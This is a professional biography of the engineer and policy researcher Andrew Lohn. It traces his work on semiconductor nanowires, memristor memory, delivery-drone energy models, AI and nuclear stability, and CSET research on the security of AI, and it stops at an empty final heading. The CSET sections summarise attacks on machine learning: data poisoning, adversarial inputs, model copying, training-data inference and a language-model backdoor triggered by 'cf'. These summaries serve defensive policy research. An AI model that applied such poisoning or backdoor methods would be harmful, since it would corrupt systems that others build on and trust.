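# Andrew Lohn: a professional biography

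## Engineering training and memory-device research at Sandia

Andrew Lohn is an engineer who works on the security of artificial intelligence and on how AI affects cyber attack and defence. He is a Senior Fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where he leads the CyberAI Project, which researches both subjects. He began his career growing semiconductor nanowires, then built and modelled experimental computer memory.

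His posts run in this order:

- University of California, Santa Cruz, roughly 2009 to 2011: doctoral research in electrical engineering.
- Sandia National Laboratories, from March 2013 or earlier until at least October 2014. Sandia is a US government laboratory, run by a contractor for the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency.
- RAND Corporation, at some point between late 2014 and early 2022: Information Scientist. RAND is a nonprofit, nonpartisan research organisation that does much of its work for the US government.
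- CSET, from some time before May 2022. CSET is a policy research centre that studies emerging technology and security.
- National Security Council (NSC) staff, 2023 and 2024: Director for Emerging Technology. The NSC staff prepares and coordinates national security policy for the US president.
- CSET again since then, with a recent spell as a visiting scientist at MIT FutureTech.

Only the dates of Lohn's White House years come from an official source, a witness biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Neither that biography nor the one on CSET's website gives dates for his other posts. The rest of the chronology is based on the affiliations listed on his dated papers and talks, so he may have started a post earlier or left it later than those dates show. His first paper dates from June 2009. *Semiconductor Nanowire Networks as Thermoelectric Platforms* (Lohn,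 Coleman and colleagues, 2011) still listed him at Santa Cruz on 1 November 2011. Sandia's catalogue lists him as an author of *Some Basic Mechanisms in Memristor Calculations* (Lohn, Haase and colleagues, 2013) in March 2013, and his last dated Sandia affiliation is on a talk of 9 October 2014. CSET lists his work newest first, with six items below his Senate testimony of May 2022, so he must have joined before then.

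### Nanowires at Santa Cruz

Lohn has a bachelor's degree in engineering from McMaster University in Canada and a PhD in electrical engineering from Santa Cruz. Both biographies also mention work at NASA, Hewlett Packard Labs and a few unnamed startups, but they don't describe what he did there or give the year of his doctorate or the title of his dissertation. His profile in Eventible's *Top Rated Speakers*, a speaker directory, includes his remark about occasionally reviving "the ghosts of my past lives" and gives the field of his doctorate as "Electrical Engineering - Nanotechnology".

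Lohn wrote most of his papers from this period with Nobuhiko Kobayashi, whose Santa Cruz laboratory grew nanowires, crystalline threads far thinner than a hair. *Optical properties and carrier dynamics of ensembles of InP nanowires* (Onishi, Lohn and Kobayashi, 2011) lists Lohn at Santa Cruz and Kobayashi at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories.

Their material was indium phosphide, a semiconductor. Manufacturers normally grow good semiconductor crystals on top of another single crystal, and the new layer copies the arrangement of atoms underneath. This requires expensive wafers of the right kind. Kobayashi, Mathai and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles of indium phosphide nanowires*, described a way to avoid this by growing single-crystal wires on a surface that need not be a single crystal. The wires tangle and fuse into a three-dimensional network.

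A network of nanowires is only useful if electricity can get through the joints between them. Lohn, Han and Kobayashi (2011) tested this with flickering light in *Surface Photovoltage Study of Indium Phosphide Nanowire Networks*. They lit one spot on the network, which frees electric charges there, and looked for the resulting voltage some distance to the side. Charges take time to travel, so the signal blurs out if the light flickers too fast. They worked out how the charges spread from the way the signal depended on the flicker rate, treating the whole network as a thin film to keep the calculation manageable.

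The main use they had in mind was making electricity from waste heat. Lohn's November 2011 talk concerned heat below about 200 °C, which steam-type engines convert poorly. A thermoelectric material turns a temperature difference directly into a voltage, and engineers rate it by a number called ZT:

ZT = S²σT / κ

Here S is the voltage per degree of temperature difference, σ the electrical conductivity, κ the thermal conductivity and T the temperature. A good thermoelectric material conducts electricity well and heat poorly, but good electrical conductors usually conduct heat well too. Thin wires help by obstructing heat. Lohn and colleagues cited work in which nanowires had raised silicon's ZT a hundredfold, and noted that nearly all such studies had looked at wires in isolation. They proposed networks of silicon wires on metal sheets, which would be cheap, large and free of the toxic or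 rare elements in ordinary thermoelectrics.

The idea got as far as working demonstrations. After Lohn left Santa Cruz, Norris, Tuan and colleagues continued the work there in *Flexible Thermoelectric Devices Based on Indium Phosphide Nanowire Networks on Copper* (2014), and a 2015 paper from the same group reported power from paired silicon and indium phosphide networks on flexible copper. A different group's generator, described in *Thermoelectric Characteristics of InAs Nanowire Networks Directly Grown on Flexible Plastic Substrates*, produced at most 0.44 billionths of a watt from a 5-degree difference, which is a long way from recovering a car's exhaust heat. That generator was a proof of concept in a different semiconductor, so it is weak evidence about how much power the Santa Cruz design could produce.

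### How a tantalum oxide memristor works

At Sandia, Lohn turned to different materials and a different purpose, joining a group under Matthew Marinella that was developing memristors. These are components whose resistance can be set by a voltage and stays the same when the power is off, so high resistance can stand for a 0 and low resistance for a 1. The circuit theorist Leon Chua proposed the memristor in 1971, and Hewlett-Packard announced a working one in 2008. Commercial interest in memristors arose because of flash memory, the kind used in phones and memory sticks, which *Deposition Control and Depth Profiling in TaOx Memristors* (Lohn, Mickel and colleagues, 2013) described as having reached its limit.

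Sandia's device has a film of tantalum oxide, some 5 to 15 nanometres thick, between a layer of tantalum, which reacts readily with oxygen, and a layer of titanium nitride, which does not. The film is deliberately made short of oxygen, and the missing atoms leave gaps called vacancies. The oxide conducts electricity where vacancies cluster. *Degenerate Resistive Switching and Ultrahigh Density Storage in Resistive Memory* (Lohn, Mickel and colleagues, 2014) describes the switching cycle as follows.

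1. Start with the device in its high-resistance state and put a positive voltage on the tantalum. Vacancies move from the tantalum side into a narrow thread through the oxide, the filament. The filament conducts better and the resistance falls.
2. At some point the filament can hold no more vacancies. New ones settle round its edge, so it gets wider, and the resistance falls further.
3. Reverse the voltage. Vacancies go back towards the tantalum, the filament keeps its width but conducts less well, and the resistance rises.

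The vacancies cannot move until the current has heated the filament enough, so a small voltage can read the resistance without changing it.

The film was difficult to make. One of Lohn's 2013 slides reads "Good oxides are bad memristors". A perfect tantalum oxide, with five oxygen atoms for every two of tantalum, is an insulator, and the usual deposition method tends to produce either that or pure metal. Lohn and colleagues made films with compositions in between by controlling the oxygen pressure in the chamber, but only a narrow range worked. Films with about 3.3 oxygen atoms per two tantalum atoms gave working devices, films with 1.9 gave some, and those with 4.2 or more gave none.

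### From one variable to two

The group developed its first model of the switching with Hewlett-Packard. In *A physical model of switching dynamics in tantalum oxide memristive devices*, Mickel, Lohn and colleagues (2013) tracked the flow of individual oxygen ions and concluded that the filament's radius alone controls the resistance. Their predictions for switching on and off agreed closely with measurements on real devices, including high-speed ones.

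Within about a year the same people had revised it. For a filament that is a plain cylinder of length d, radius r and conductivity σ,

R = d / (σπr²)

so the resistance depends on conductivity as well as radius. In the newer model, which starts from the flow of heat, switching on mostly changes the radius and switching off changes the conductivity. The 2013 model was a good description of half the cycle, on this view.

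Lohn pursued one consequence of the revision, which is that a wide, poorly conducting filament and a narrow, highly conducting one can have the same resistance but lose heat differently. The wide one loses more heat through the electrodes, so it needs more power before it starts to switch. This "activation power" can store data in addition to the resistance. The experimenter writes the data by setting the filament's width with a positive current and then its conductivity with a negative voltage, and reads it by measuring the resistance and then raising the power until the resistance begins to change. Lohn and colleagues showed about 100 distinguishable states in one device, or nearly seven bits, compared with one bit in an ordinary cell.

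In a Sandia poster, *Discovery of Hidden Dimensions in Information Space and Ultra-High Density Memory*, Lohn, Mickel and Marinella equated the method with seven to ten more years of Moore's law for memory, the historical doubling of how much fits on a chip. Sandia filed for a patent in August 2014 and received it two years later (Sandia National Laboratories, *Multilevel resistive information storage and retrieval*, 2016). But the 100 states came from a single device on a laboratory bench, and reading the second number nudges the device towards changing its contents. According to the paper, a competitive product would also need new analog circuits to make the method fast and compact.

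### Manufacture and failure

A memory cell is of little use to industry unless factories can make it alongside ordinary transistors in the standard process, called CMOS. Lohn, Stevens and colleagues (2013), in *A CMOS Compatible, Forming Free TaOx ReRAM*, reported a way to do this across whole wafers. (ReRAM, or resistive random access memory, is the usual name for this type of memory.) One step heats the wafer to 400 °C, which the team had worried would ruin the oxide, but the film survived. Most memristors need an initial jolt of high voltage to create the filament, and Sandia's 3.3-volt transistors could not supply it. The new devices came out already nearly switched on and needed no jolt. The team suspected that the heating caused this but had not confirmed it.

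The main result was the endurance of one device, which went through more than 100,000 on-off cycles before its high resistance fell to less than twice its low resistance, too close to tell apart reliably. That was about the same endurance as flash memory. The record for research devices was a trillion cycles, about ten million times more, but the record-holding devices were not compatible with a CMOS production line. In all but one of the Sandia devices, the high-resistance state degraded steadily with use. Research devices made with oxide from the same machine did not have this problem.

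Other devices failed suddenly. They stuck in the low-resistance state and no voltage could switch them back, which was the most common abrupt failure the group saw. In *Mechanism of electrical shorting failure mode in resistive switching*, Lohn, Mickel and Marinella (2014) proposed that vacancies had built up at the titanium nitride electrode. Normally only the tantalum side supplies vacancies. With a reservoir on each side, a voltage in either direction pushes vacancies into the filament, so the filament can only widen.

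Their evidence was indirect, since nobody can easily look inside a filament a few nanometres across in a sealed device. It came from the heat model, which has a different equation for each kind of change. Write ΔT for the heating needed before vacancies move, and A and B for constants of the device. The power needed to continue switching is then

P = AΔT / (R − R_min) when the radius is changing, and

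P = BΔT / (R_max − R) when the conductivity is changing.

The required power increases as the resistance falls in the first case, where the filament widens, and as the resistance rises in the second. A shorted device under negative voltage followed the first equation, whereas a healthy device would have followed the second. In the fit, the filament's radius grew from 6.6 to 8.2 nanometres.

The first equation also explains why some shorted devices recover. As R approaches R_min, the power required goes to infinity. If the stray reservoir is exhausted before that point, more negative voltage starts to pull vacancies out again and the device recovers. Otherwise the short is permanent. Lohn and colleagues showed a recovery in one device, whose resistance fell and then rose under the same polarity.

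The inference is neat, and the sign of the slope is hard to explain otherwise within their model. The fitted numbers are less convincing, because the temperature at which vacancies start to move was 1,750 kelvin in the dead device and 1,200 kelvin in the one that recovered. That is a wide gap for a value that should depend mainly on the material.

Later work has supported the explanation of switching on better than the explanation of switching off. *Strong radial electric field scaling near nanoscale conductive filaments* (Jacobs-Gedrim, Wahby and colleagues, 2026), by a Sandia-led team that includes Marinella, describes switching on as well understood, but switching off as the subject of decades of controversy and the main obstacle to the technology. X-ray experiments found a ring of extra oxygen around the filament, which means that oxygen moves sideways as well as along the current. This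 cannot be explained by vacancies simply going straight back to the tantalum. The 2026 paper proposes that charge on the filament's surface creates a sideways electric field that grows stronger as the filament gets thinner. The calculated field reaches 100,000 to a million volts per centimetre around a filament 1 nanometre across. The paper also cites imaging that puts filament radii in tantalum oxide between 0.5 and 7.5 nanometres, so the single smooth cylinder in Lohn's model was about the right size, but the model was probably too simple because filaments often contain finer strands.

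### What the memory was for

Marinella's *Development of an Ultra Scalable, Low Power, Rad-Hard Nonvolatile Memory* (2012) presented Sandia's programme to develop such devices as a route to spacecraft memory that radiation would not corrupt. Lohn co-wrote *A Comparison of the Radiation Response of TaOx and TiO2 Memristors* (2013) with McLain and colleagues.

The second purpose was a "neuromorphic accelerator", a chip for running neural networks. Marinella, Mickel and colleagues (2014), in *Development, Characterization, and Modeling of a TaOx ReRAM for a Neuromorphic Accelerator*, described a grid of wires with a memristor at every crossing. Each memristor's conductance represents one of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. The rows carry the inputs as voltages, and each memristor passes a current equal to voltage times conductance. The column wires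 add these currents, so the grid does in one step the multiplying and adding that take up most of a neural network's computation. The Sandia team cited another group's simulation, in which this approach used a sixteenth of the power and a sixth of the chip area of a conventional design.

Noise reduced accuracy in the simulations. On a standard test of reading handwritten digits, a network trained in ordinary software scored 96%. With its weights copied into simulated memristors, it scored 88% in the better circuit layout and 69% in the worse one, once the model included the variability of real devices. Training on the grid itself was harder because the random error in each write was about a million times larger than the adjustment required. Pulsing one row at a time worked and reached 91.8%, but adjusting every row and column at once, which would have been faster, never converged.

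Marinella and colleagues suggested two physical causes for the variability. One was that filaments with the same resistance can have different internal states, so the same pulse changes them by different amounts. Lohn had been trying to use this effect to increase storage capacity, but in a neural network it would introduce an error that the circuit could not detect.

Lohn also wrote about this application. *Memristors as Synapses in Artificial Neural Networks* (2014), by Lohn, Mickel and colleagues, is a chapter in the Springer volume *Cybersecurity Systems for Human Cognition Augmentation*, so he had published on AI in a cybersecurity book before he left device physics for policy research at RAND.

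## Policy research at RAND: delivery drones, nuclear stability and military AI

Lohn probably arrived at RAND between October 2014, when he gave his last dated Sandia talk, and 28 May 2016, the earliest access date in the reference list of *What's the Buzz?* (2017), his study of delivery drones. He was an associate engineer in August 2017, according to StateScoop's *Neighborhoods should build drone delivery centers, report says*, and an engineer by the end of April 2018, according to Lohn and Geist's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018). He presumably became an Information Scientist after that.

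He had already used AI to route drones, identify whale calls and predict the results of basketball games, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*.

### Delivery drones

In 2017 Amazon, Google, UPS and others were testing drones that could carry small packages to people's homes. City officials had little information to help them decide whether to welcome the drones, because nobody had run a large drone delivery system and the companies kept their designs and business plans secret. Lohn thought simple equations could provide some of that information by showing roughly how big each problem would be and which choices would make it better or worse.

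He imagined a city with people spread evenly across it. A truck carries several hundred packages and takes a short route through all its stops. A drone carries one package from the nearest drone centre and flies back empty. The centres form a honeycomb, so each serves a hexagon. The distances are then

truck driving between stops = 0.765 √(A × S)

average one-way drone flight = 0.377 √(A / D)

where A is the area of the city, S the number of truck stops and D the number of drone centres. The 0.765 comes from a standard approximation to the travelling salesman problem, the puzzle of finding the shortest route through a set of points. The 0.377 is the average distance from the middle of a hexagon to the points inside it, if the hexagon has an area of 1. Lohn multiplied the distances by the energy each vehicle uses per kilometre, then added the trucks' runs from the warehouse and the energy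 drones need to climb.

He applied this to four model cities. The last column below follows from his formula.

| Model city | Area (km²) | Packages per day | Packages per truck stop | Energy per package, trucks only (kWh) | Average one-way flight, one centre (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles-sized | 1,500 | 250,000 | 3 | 0.24 | 14.6 |
| Tokyo-sized | 2,500 | 700,000 | 10 | 0.16 | 18.9 |
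| Kigali-sized | 750 | 45,000 | 1 | 0.49 | 10.3 |
| Minneapolis-sized | 150 | 18,000 | 2 | 0.24 | 4.6 |

In the Los Angeles-sized city, if a single company made all the deliveries, its trucks would drive about 8,600 km a day between stops, plus the runs from the warehouse. Drones flying from one centre would cover about 7.3 million km to deliver the same packages. A drone uses far less energy per kilometre than a truck, but not hundreds of times less, so the drones would use more energy overall.

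Lohn found that drones operating from one centre could raise the energy used per package by a little over 10% in the Kigali-sized city and about tenfold in the Tokyo-sized one. Much of the difference comes from trucks being more efficient in the Tokyo-sized city, where they deliver ten packages at an average stop, than in the Kigali-sized city, where they deliver one.

Drones also save less driving than one might expect, because a truck can skip a stop only if drones deliver every package for that stop. Lohn considered 86% a plausible share of packages for drones to deliver, based on how many of Amazon's products weigh under five pounds. At ten packages per stop, his formula implies that trucks would still make about three quarters of their stops at that share.

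His proposed remedy was more drone centres. With four centres, each serves a quarter of the city, and because distances shrink with the square root of area, the typical trip should halve. His formula gives the same result for the Los Angeles-sized city, where the average flight falls from 14.6 km to 7.3 km. The longest flight, which he calculated separately, falls from 24 km to 12 km. The energy used in level flight falls by more than half, because a drone with a shorter maximum trip can carry a smaller battery and so also uses less energy per kilometre.

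With up to 20 centres, drones used about 30% less energy than trucks in the Kigali-sized and Minneapolis-sized cities, but still almost three times as much in the Tokyo-sized one. Taking off and landing use about 0.12 kWh per delivery for a 2 kg package and a 2 kg battery. That is three quarters of the energy a truck uses per package in the Tokyo-sized city, although Lohn described it as often negligible. Adding centres does not reduce this energy, because it does not depend on distance.

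### Fleet size, crowded skies and noise

More centres also mean fewer drones, up to a point. Lohn treated each centre as a queue and used the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for working out how many operators a call centre needs. Let d be the number of drones at a centre and a the average number in use, which is orders per hour multiplied by hours per trip. The chance that an order has to wait is

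P = X / (Y + X), with X = (aᵈ / d!) × d / (d − a) and Y = the sum of aⁱ / i! for i from 0 to d − 1.

In the Los Angeles-sized city, with 86% of packages going by drone over a 16-hour day at 80 km/h, about 4,900 drones would be in the air at any moment if they all flew from one centre. Four centres would cut that to about 2,450. Both figures exclude the time spent climbing and landing. But orders arrive at random, and a small centre is less able to absorb a surge than a large one. Each centre therefore needs spare drones, and one more spare at each of 100 centres adds 100 drones to the fleet. Past a certain number of centres, the total fleet starts to grow again. The fleet is also larger if competing companies don't share drones. Lohn had no figures for the cost of a drone or a centre, so he could not identify the cheapest arrangement.

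He treated congestion and privacy as a single question, which was how many drones a person should expect to have nearby. At distance r from a centre that serves a circle of radius R,

drones nearby = (2F / D) × (1 − r²/R²) × l² / (2rv)

Here F is the number of flights per hour across the city, v is the speed of the drones and l is the distance within which a drone counts as nearby. Lohn set l at 200 metres, roughly what a wide-angle camera sees from a height of 100 metres. The first bracket counts trips out and back, and the second removes those that end before they reach r. With one centre, almost a quarter of the Los Angeles-sized city should have a drone within camera range half the time. Extra centres cut this sharply, since drones no longer have to cross one district to reach another. Residents who oppose a drone centre in their neighbourhood might therefore see fewer drones if they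 accepted it.

The noise estimate is the roughest part of the study, because nobody had published measurements for these aircraft. Lohn assumed a drone as loud as a power mower, 90 decibels at 1 metre. Sound intensity falls with the square of distance, so at 100 metres the level drops by 40 decibels to 50, about the background level in a city. Volume rises with the logarithm of the number of drones, so it would take 100 of them directly overhead to match city traffic at 70 decibels. These figures apply at cruising height, but every delivery involves a descent, and by the same rule a single drone 10 metres above a doorstep also produces 70 decibels.

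Lohn listed several things he had left out, including drones that carry more than one package and trucks that act as moving drone centres. He recommended policies that encourage drone delivery in some cities, discourage it in others, and promote many centres over one in large cities.

### How the energy result compares with other studies

Researchers from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere were more optimistic. In *Energy use and life cycle greenhouse gas emissions of drones*, a paper in *Nature Communications*, they found that delivery by small drone had a lower impact than ground delivery in most of the cases they examined.

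The two studies describe different systems. The *Nature Communications* study put the practical range of a multi-rotor drone at about 4 km with the batteries of the time, so its drones needed a network of urban warehouses. If a drone can reach customers no more than 4 km away, Lohn's geometry gives about 36 centres for the Los Angeles-sized city, but his comparison of cities stopped at 20. His tenfold increase is better read as a warning about a bad layout than as a forecast. It comes from a single centre in the Tokyo-sized city, where the farthest customer is 31 km away, and he could calculate it because his model lets the battery grow to suit the trip.

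They also measured different things. Lohn counted the energy that vehicles use, while the other team counted greenhouse gas emissions over the whole life cycle, including those from the extra warehouses. A drone running on clean electricity can use more energy than a diesel truck and still emit less. Lohn made the same point about renewable power.

The two studies still disagree about energy efficiency. Lohn found that a truck was about ten times as efficient as a drone per kilogram carried one kilometre, while the other team found that drones use less energy per package-kilometre. The results probably differ because the studies divide a truck's fuel among its packages differently. Lohn divided it among 250 packages, as though the truck were always full.

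Other work falls in between. In *The Energy Implications of Drones for Package Delivery*, Lohn's RAND colleague Gulden (2017) simulated moving the lightest 20% of UPS stops in Minneapolis to drones, and found that trucks and drones needed the same order of magnitude of energy. That fits Lohn's results for a city of that size. More recently, Argonne National Laboratory researchers modelled Chicago in *Comparing Regional Energy Consumption for Direct Drone and Truck Deliveries* and found that drones need 15.8% more energy than battery electric vehicles on an average windy day. As delivery fleets become electric, drones lose the advantage of cleaner power, and the distance they fly matters more.

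### AI and nuclear war

Lohn's next subject gave him much less to calculate. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, looked ahead to 2040. Edward Geist was a nuclear security researcher at RAND with a doctorate in Russian history. Their main source was a series of three workshops:

- On 1 May 2017, 16 people met in Santa Monica, many of them from RAND. They worked through possible future crises, such as Pakistan using small nuclear weapons to drive back an Indian invasion.
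- On 25 May, 19 people met in San Francisco, among them prominent AI researchers and weapons experts from the national laboratories. They debated what AI could do.
- On 9 June, 15 people met in Arlington, Virginia, including officials from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department. They discussed how to respond.

The result is a summary of informed opinion, which is weaker evidence than a test or measurement. The participants spoke anonymously, so readers can't check who held which view.

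The central argument starts from deterrence, the idea that a country has little reason to launch a surprise nuclear attack if its victim could still hit back. Russia and China rely heavily on missiles that move by road or rail, which an attacker would struggle to find. If an AI system could combine satellite images, drone footage and other data well enough to follow every launcher, their owner could lose them all in a first strike. That country might build more weapons, or plan to fire them before they could be destroyed, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

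This can happen even if the AI doesn't work, because the country with the launchers only has to believe that it might, and it cannot inspect its rival's software to find out. Geist and Lohn thought that a system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that does, because it leaves both sides uncertain. They pointed to Status-6, a Russian project for a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a huge warhead, as an example of what a country may build when it doubts that its existing missiles would survive.

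They also had reason to doubt that such a system would work well. Unpublished RAND modelling showed that finding a launcher is not enough, because it can drive away while the weapon is in flight. Even with a flight time of ten minutes, destroying one launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. One or two accurate cruise missiles would suffice if launched from nearby. This led to a proposal that countries agree not to base such weapons within a certain distance of each other's launchers, because inspectors can verify the location of missiles much more easily than the capabilities of an algorithm.

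Geist and Lohn sorted the experts into three camps. "Complacents" thought the technical problems were too hard for AI to make much difference by 2040, because there was too little data and decoys were too easy to build. "Alarmists" expected AI to upset the nuclear balance, whether it worked or only seemed to, and many wanted it kept out of nuclear decisions altogether. "Subversionists" concentrated on what an enemy could do to the AI. The experts' views did not follow professional lines as one might expect. In San Francisco, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists decided that AI could track launchers. A group that included a leading expert on fooling neural networks disagreed.

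The workshops also considered an AI adviser that would recommend what to do in a crisis but have no control over weapons. Geist and Lohn thought this plausible by 2040 for at least some parts of the decision. Nobody has fought a nuclear exchange, so there is no real data to train the system on, although human advisers have the same problem. Leaders might trust it because AI had worked well in everyday tasks that have little in common with nuclear war. But a good adviser could reduce human error. In their most optimistic scenario, a country would share its adviser's algorithm with its rivals, so that everyone knew what would provoke it.

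### Three ways to subvert an AI system

The Subversionists' concern is the part of the paper closest to Lohn's later career. Geist and Lohn described three methods of attack.

An AI system runs on computers, so it can be hacked in the ordinary way. An intruder can change its input data, its output or what appears on the operator's screen.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the system is learning. Most AI systems learn from examples, so an attacker who can alter the examples can change what the system learns. An insider might swap files, or someone might plant false samples in public data. In the nuclear case, an enemy could poison the data without touching a computer, by behaving misleadingly for years so that the system learns a false idea of normal activity.

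Input manipulation works on a finished system. Researchers had shown that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier assign whatever label the attacker chose. The attacker doesn't need access to the system, because an input that fools one model often fools another. Manipulating the inputs to a nuclear warning system would be harder than changing pixels, and might mean moving forces in a particular pattern or releasing statements in a particular order.

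These weaknesses can either strengthen or undermine nuclear stability. If a country is confident that it can hide its launchers from an enemy's AI, it has less reason to fear a first strike. But it will be more tempted to strike first if it thinks it has found a pattern of missile launches that the enemy's warning system will classify as harmless. Lohn later wrote about attacks on machine learning in more detail at CSET.

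### How the nuclear argument has fared

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites the paper as part of a fast-growing literature, with several more studies in 2025. He accepts that perception is important, and says people tend to overrate a new technology at first and then, once disappointed, underrate it even after it improves. Geist and Lohn's participants had similarly expected the riskiest time to come just after AI gained a new ability.

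Horowitz is more sceptical about launcher tracking. An attacker would have to follow every launcher across a large country at once, pass the locations to its weapons and hit them all before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. He thinks the risk would make most attackers hesitate. He also argues that armed forces want their systems to work and to stay under their control, which should make them slow to hand nuclear tasks to unreliable software. That is a fair answer to the fear that governments will adopt AI recklessly, but a weaker answer to the original argument, in which the frightened country is reacting to another country's AI.

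Geist and Lohn worried that AI would weaken a country's confidence in its ability to hit back. Horowitz also expects the reverse effect, in which countries that already lack this confidence are the ones that use AI in dangerous ways. If both are right, the two effects could reinforce each other. Horowitz stresses that there is still almost no evidence on how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems, so the 2018 argument remains plausible but untested.

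In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't cover the two cases that Geist and Lohn examined, AI tracking systems and AI advisers, because in both humans still decide whether to launch.

### The ethics of military AI

Lohn and six colleagues wrote *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), a broader study for the US Air Force. The team interviewed 29 experts, including Geist, and surveyed about 2,500 people in the United States online. Respondents generally supported military investment in AI but wanted a human to authorise any attack that would kill people. They were more willing to allow autonomous weapons if US forces were losing a battle, especially against an enemy that was using such weapons.

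Morgan and colleagues divided the risks into ethical, operational and strategic. The operational risks include hacking, data poisoning and adversarial attacks, the same three methods as in the nuclear paper. The team advised the Air Force to continue developing military AI, to keep human control at a level suited to each situation, and to explore confidence-building measures with China and Russia.

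The team did the research for the study between October 2017 and September 2018 and delivered it in October 2018, but the report was not approved for public release until March 2020. Its publication date therefore does not show that Lohn was still at RAND in 2020. He left sometime between late 2018 and the spring of 2022, by which time he was at CSET.

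## Joining CSET: the security of AI, the cost of computing and testimony to Congress

Lohn joined CSET between January 2019, when the centre opened, and December 2020, when it published his primer *Hacking AI*. He probably started at least a little before December 2020, because his CSET publication list has one earlier item, on attacks that exploit the way software resizes images.

He worked in the CyberAI Project. Ben Buchanan, who had written a book on how states use hacking, directed the project at the time, and John Bansemer later took over. Lohn told a Senate subcommittee in 2022 that CSET uses no classified sources. This limits its work, because governments and companies keep much of what they know about hacking secret.

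Until 2023 he wrote mostly about how to attack and protect AI systems, how long the growth in AI computing could last, and whether AI would help hackers more than defenders.

### Attacks on AI systems

At RAND, Lohn had described data poisoning and input manipulation as ways to subvert a nuclear warning system. *Hacking AI* covered both for a general policy audience and added attacks that steal information. With enough queries, an attacker who can see only a model's answers can build a close copy of it. Models also tend to give more confident answers about examples in their training data, so an unusually confident answer about one patient may reveal that the patient's record was in that data. An attacker can also recover a face from a face-recognition system by starting with a random image and keeping changes that raise the system's confidence that it shows a particular person.

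To show how easy input manipulation is, Lohn altered a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown landmark. A common image classifier labeled the original a castle with 85.8% confidence. After changes too small for a person to notice, it labeled the picture a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier, and forcing a specific wrong answer is harder without one.

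Lohn concluded that defenders were losing. A software company can usually patch a vulnerability, but a model's weaknesses come from what it has learned, and retraining it costs more than finding a new attack. He advised policymakers to weigh the risks case by case and to rely on the system around the model for protection. For example, a sticker might make a stop sign look like a 45 mph sign to a car's camera, but the car can still stop if its laser detects crossing traffic. He also suggested that the United States refrain from attacking other countries' AI, because it had the most to lose if such attacks became normal.

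Six months later, *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) examined the resources that developers share. Most developers download datasets, pretrained models and code libraries rather than build their own. Google used such libraries to cut its translation program from 500,000 lines of code to 500, but one of those libraries, TensorFlow, has 2.5 million lines of its own. A saboteur who corrupts a shared resource can affect everyone who builds on it.

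Researchers had already demonstrated such attacks. One team made a model mistake planes for frogs by slightly altering pictures of frogs while keeping their correct labels. Another trained a language model to change its classification of a review whenever the text contained an unusual letter pair such as "cf", and the trigger could still work after retraining on new data. The libraries also had ordinary software flaws. TensorFlow's security page listed 34 vulnerabilities for 2020, up from two for 2019.

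Lohn made ten recommendations. The most concrete were a government list of the most critical components, a repository of checked copies with digital fingerprints that would reveal tampering, "red teams" that attack AI systems to test them, and grants for routine security work. He also wanted the United States to remain the main host of shared AI resources, and warned that cutting off rivals could lead them to build their own sites.

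In 2022 Lohn could point to few publicly reported attacks on AI outside the laboratory, but there are more cases now. INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, describes the Pravda Network, a Russian-linked operation that has put manipulated content into open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia, where AI developers may later collect it. The institute also cites manipulations of Wikipedia and of LAION, a large public collection of captioned images, as evidence that small changes can get into training data. These cases support Lohn's point that the shared resources are exposed, but they are weaker evidence that anyone has changed what a major model learned.

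Lohn also helped organise the workshop that led to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), which covered the legal side of such attacks.

### Why the growth in computing could not last

His most testable forecast from these years concerned training compute. In 2018 OpenAI researchers had found that the compute used for record-breaking models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about every two years before that. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Micah Musser, a research analyst at CSET, asked how long the faster trend could continue.

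A doubling every 3.4 months means growth of

2^(12/3.4) ≈ 11.5 times in a year, and

2^(48/3.4) ≈ 18,000 times in four years.

They started with the cost of computing, which they measured in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion calculations per second, and a laptop would need about a year to do as much. It cost about $450 on Google's chips if they ran constantly at top speed. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, which would cost about $1.65 million at that rate. By the end of 2021 the trend line had reached just over a million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost more than $450 million.

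A single model would then cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), by October 2022, and as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023. It would pass the cost of a year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy (about $450 billion), in October 2024, and the whole of US GDP in June 2026. Cheaper chips would make little difference, because halving the price would offset only one doubling, which takes 3.4 months. Even if prices halved every two years, the cost would pass US GDP in May 2027.

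Chip supply was another limit. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. If the trend continued, training one model would require every chip in every data centre for three years by December 2025. They acknowledged that 35 million was probably too high, but even a tenfold error would move the date by only about a year.

They thought engineering was arguably the hardest limit. The largest models no longer fitted on one processor. Each copy of Megatron-Turing, an Nvidia and Microsoft model with 530 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), occupied 280 processors. Its layers were divided among 35 servers, and each layer was split across eight processors. The processors have to pass results to one another constantly, and in a big enough system the connections between them become congested.

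The slowdown appeared to have already begun, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend line predicted for its release date.

Lohn and Musser expected AI progress to continue but to depend more on better algorithms and on specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and probably cost only tens of thousands of dollars to train. But they doubted that efficiency could fully make up for slower growth in compute. Between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given standard of image recognition by a factor of 25, while the compute used for record-setting models had grown 300,000-fold. They recommended training more AI researchers and admitting more from abroad, offering researchers technical training as well as computing time, and giving vetted outsiders access to the largest models.

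### Talent and diminishing returns

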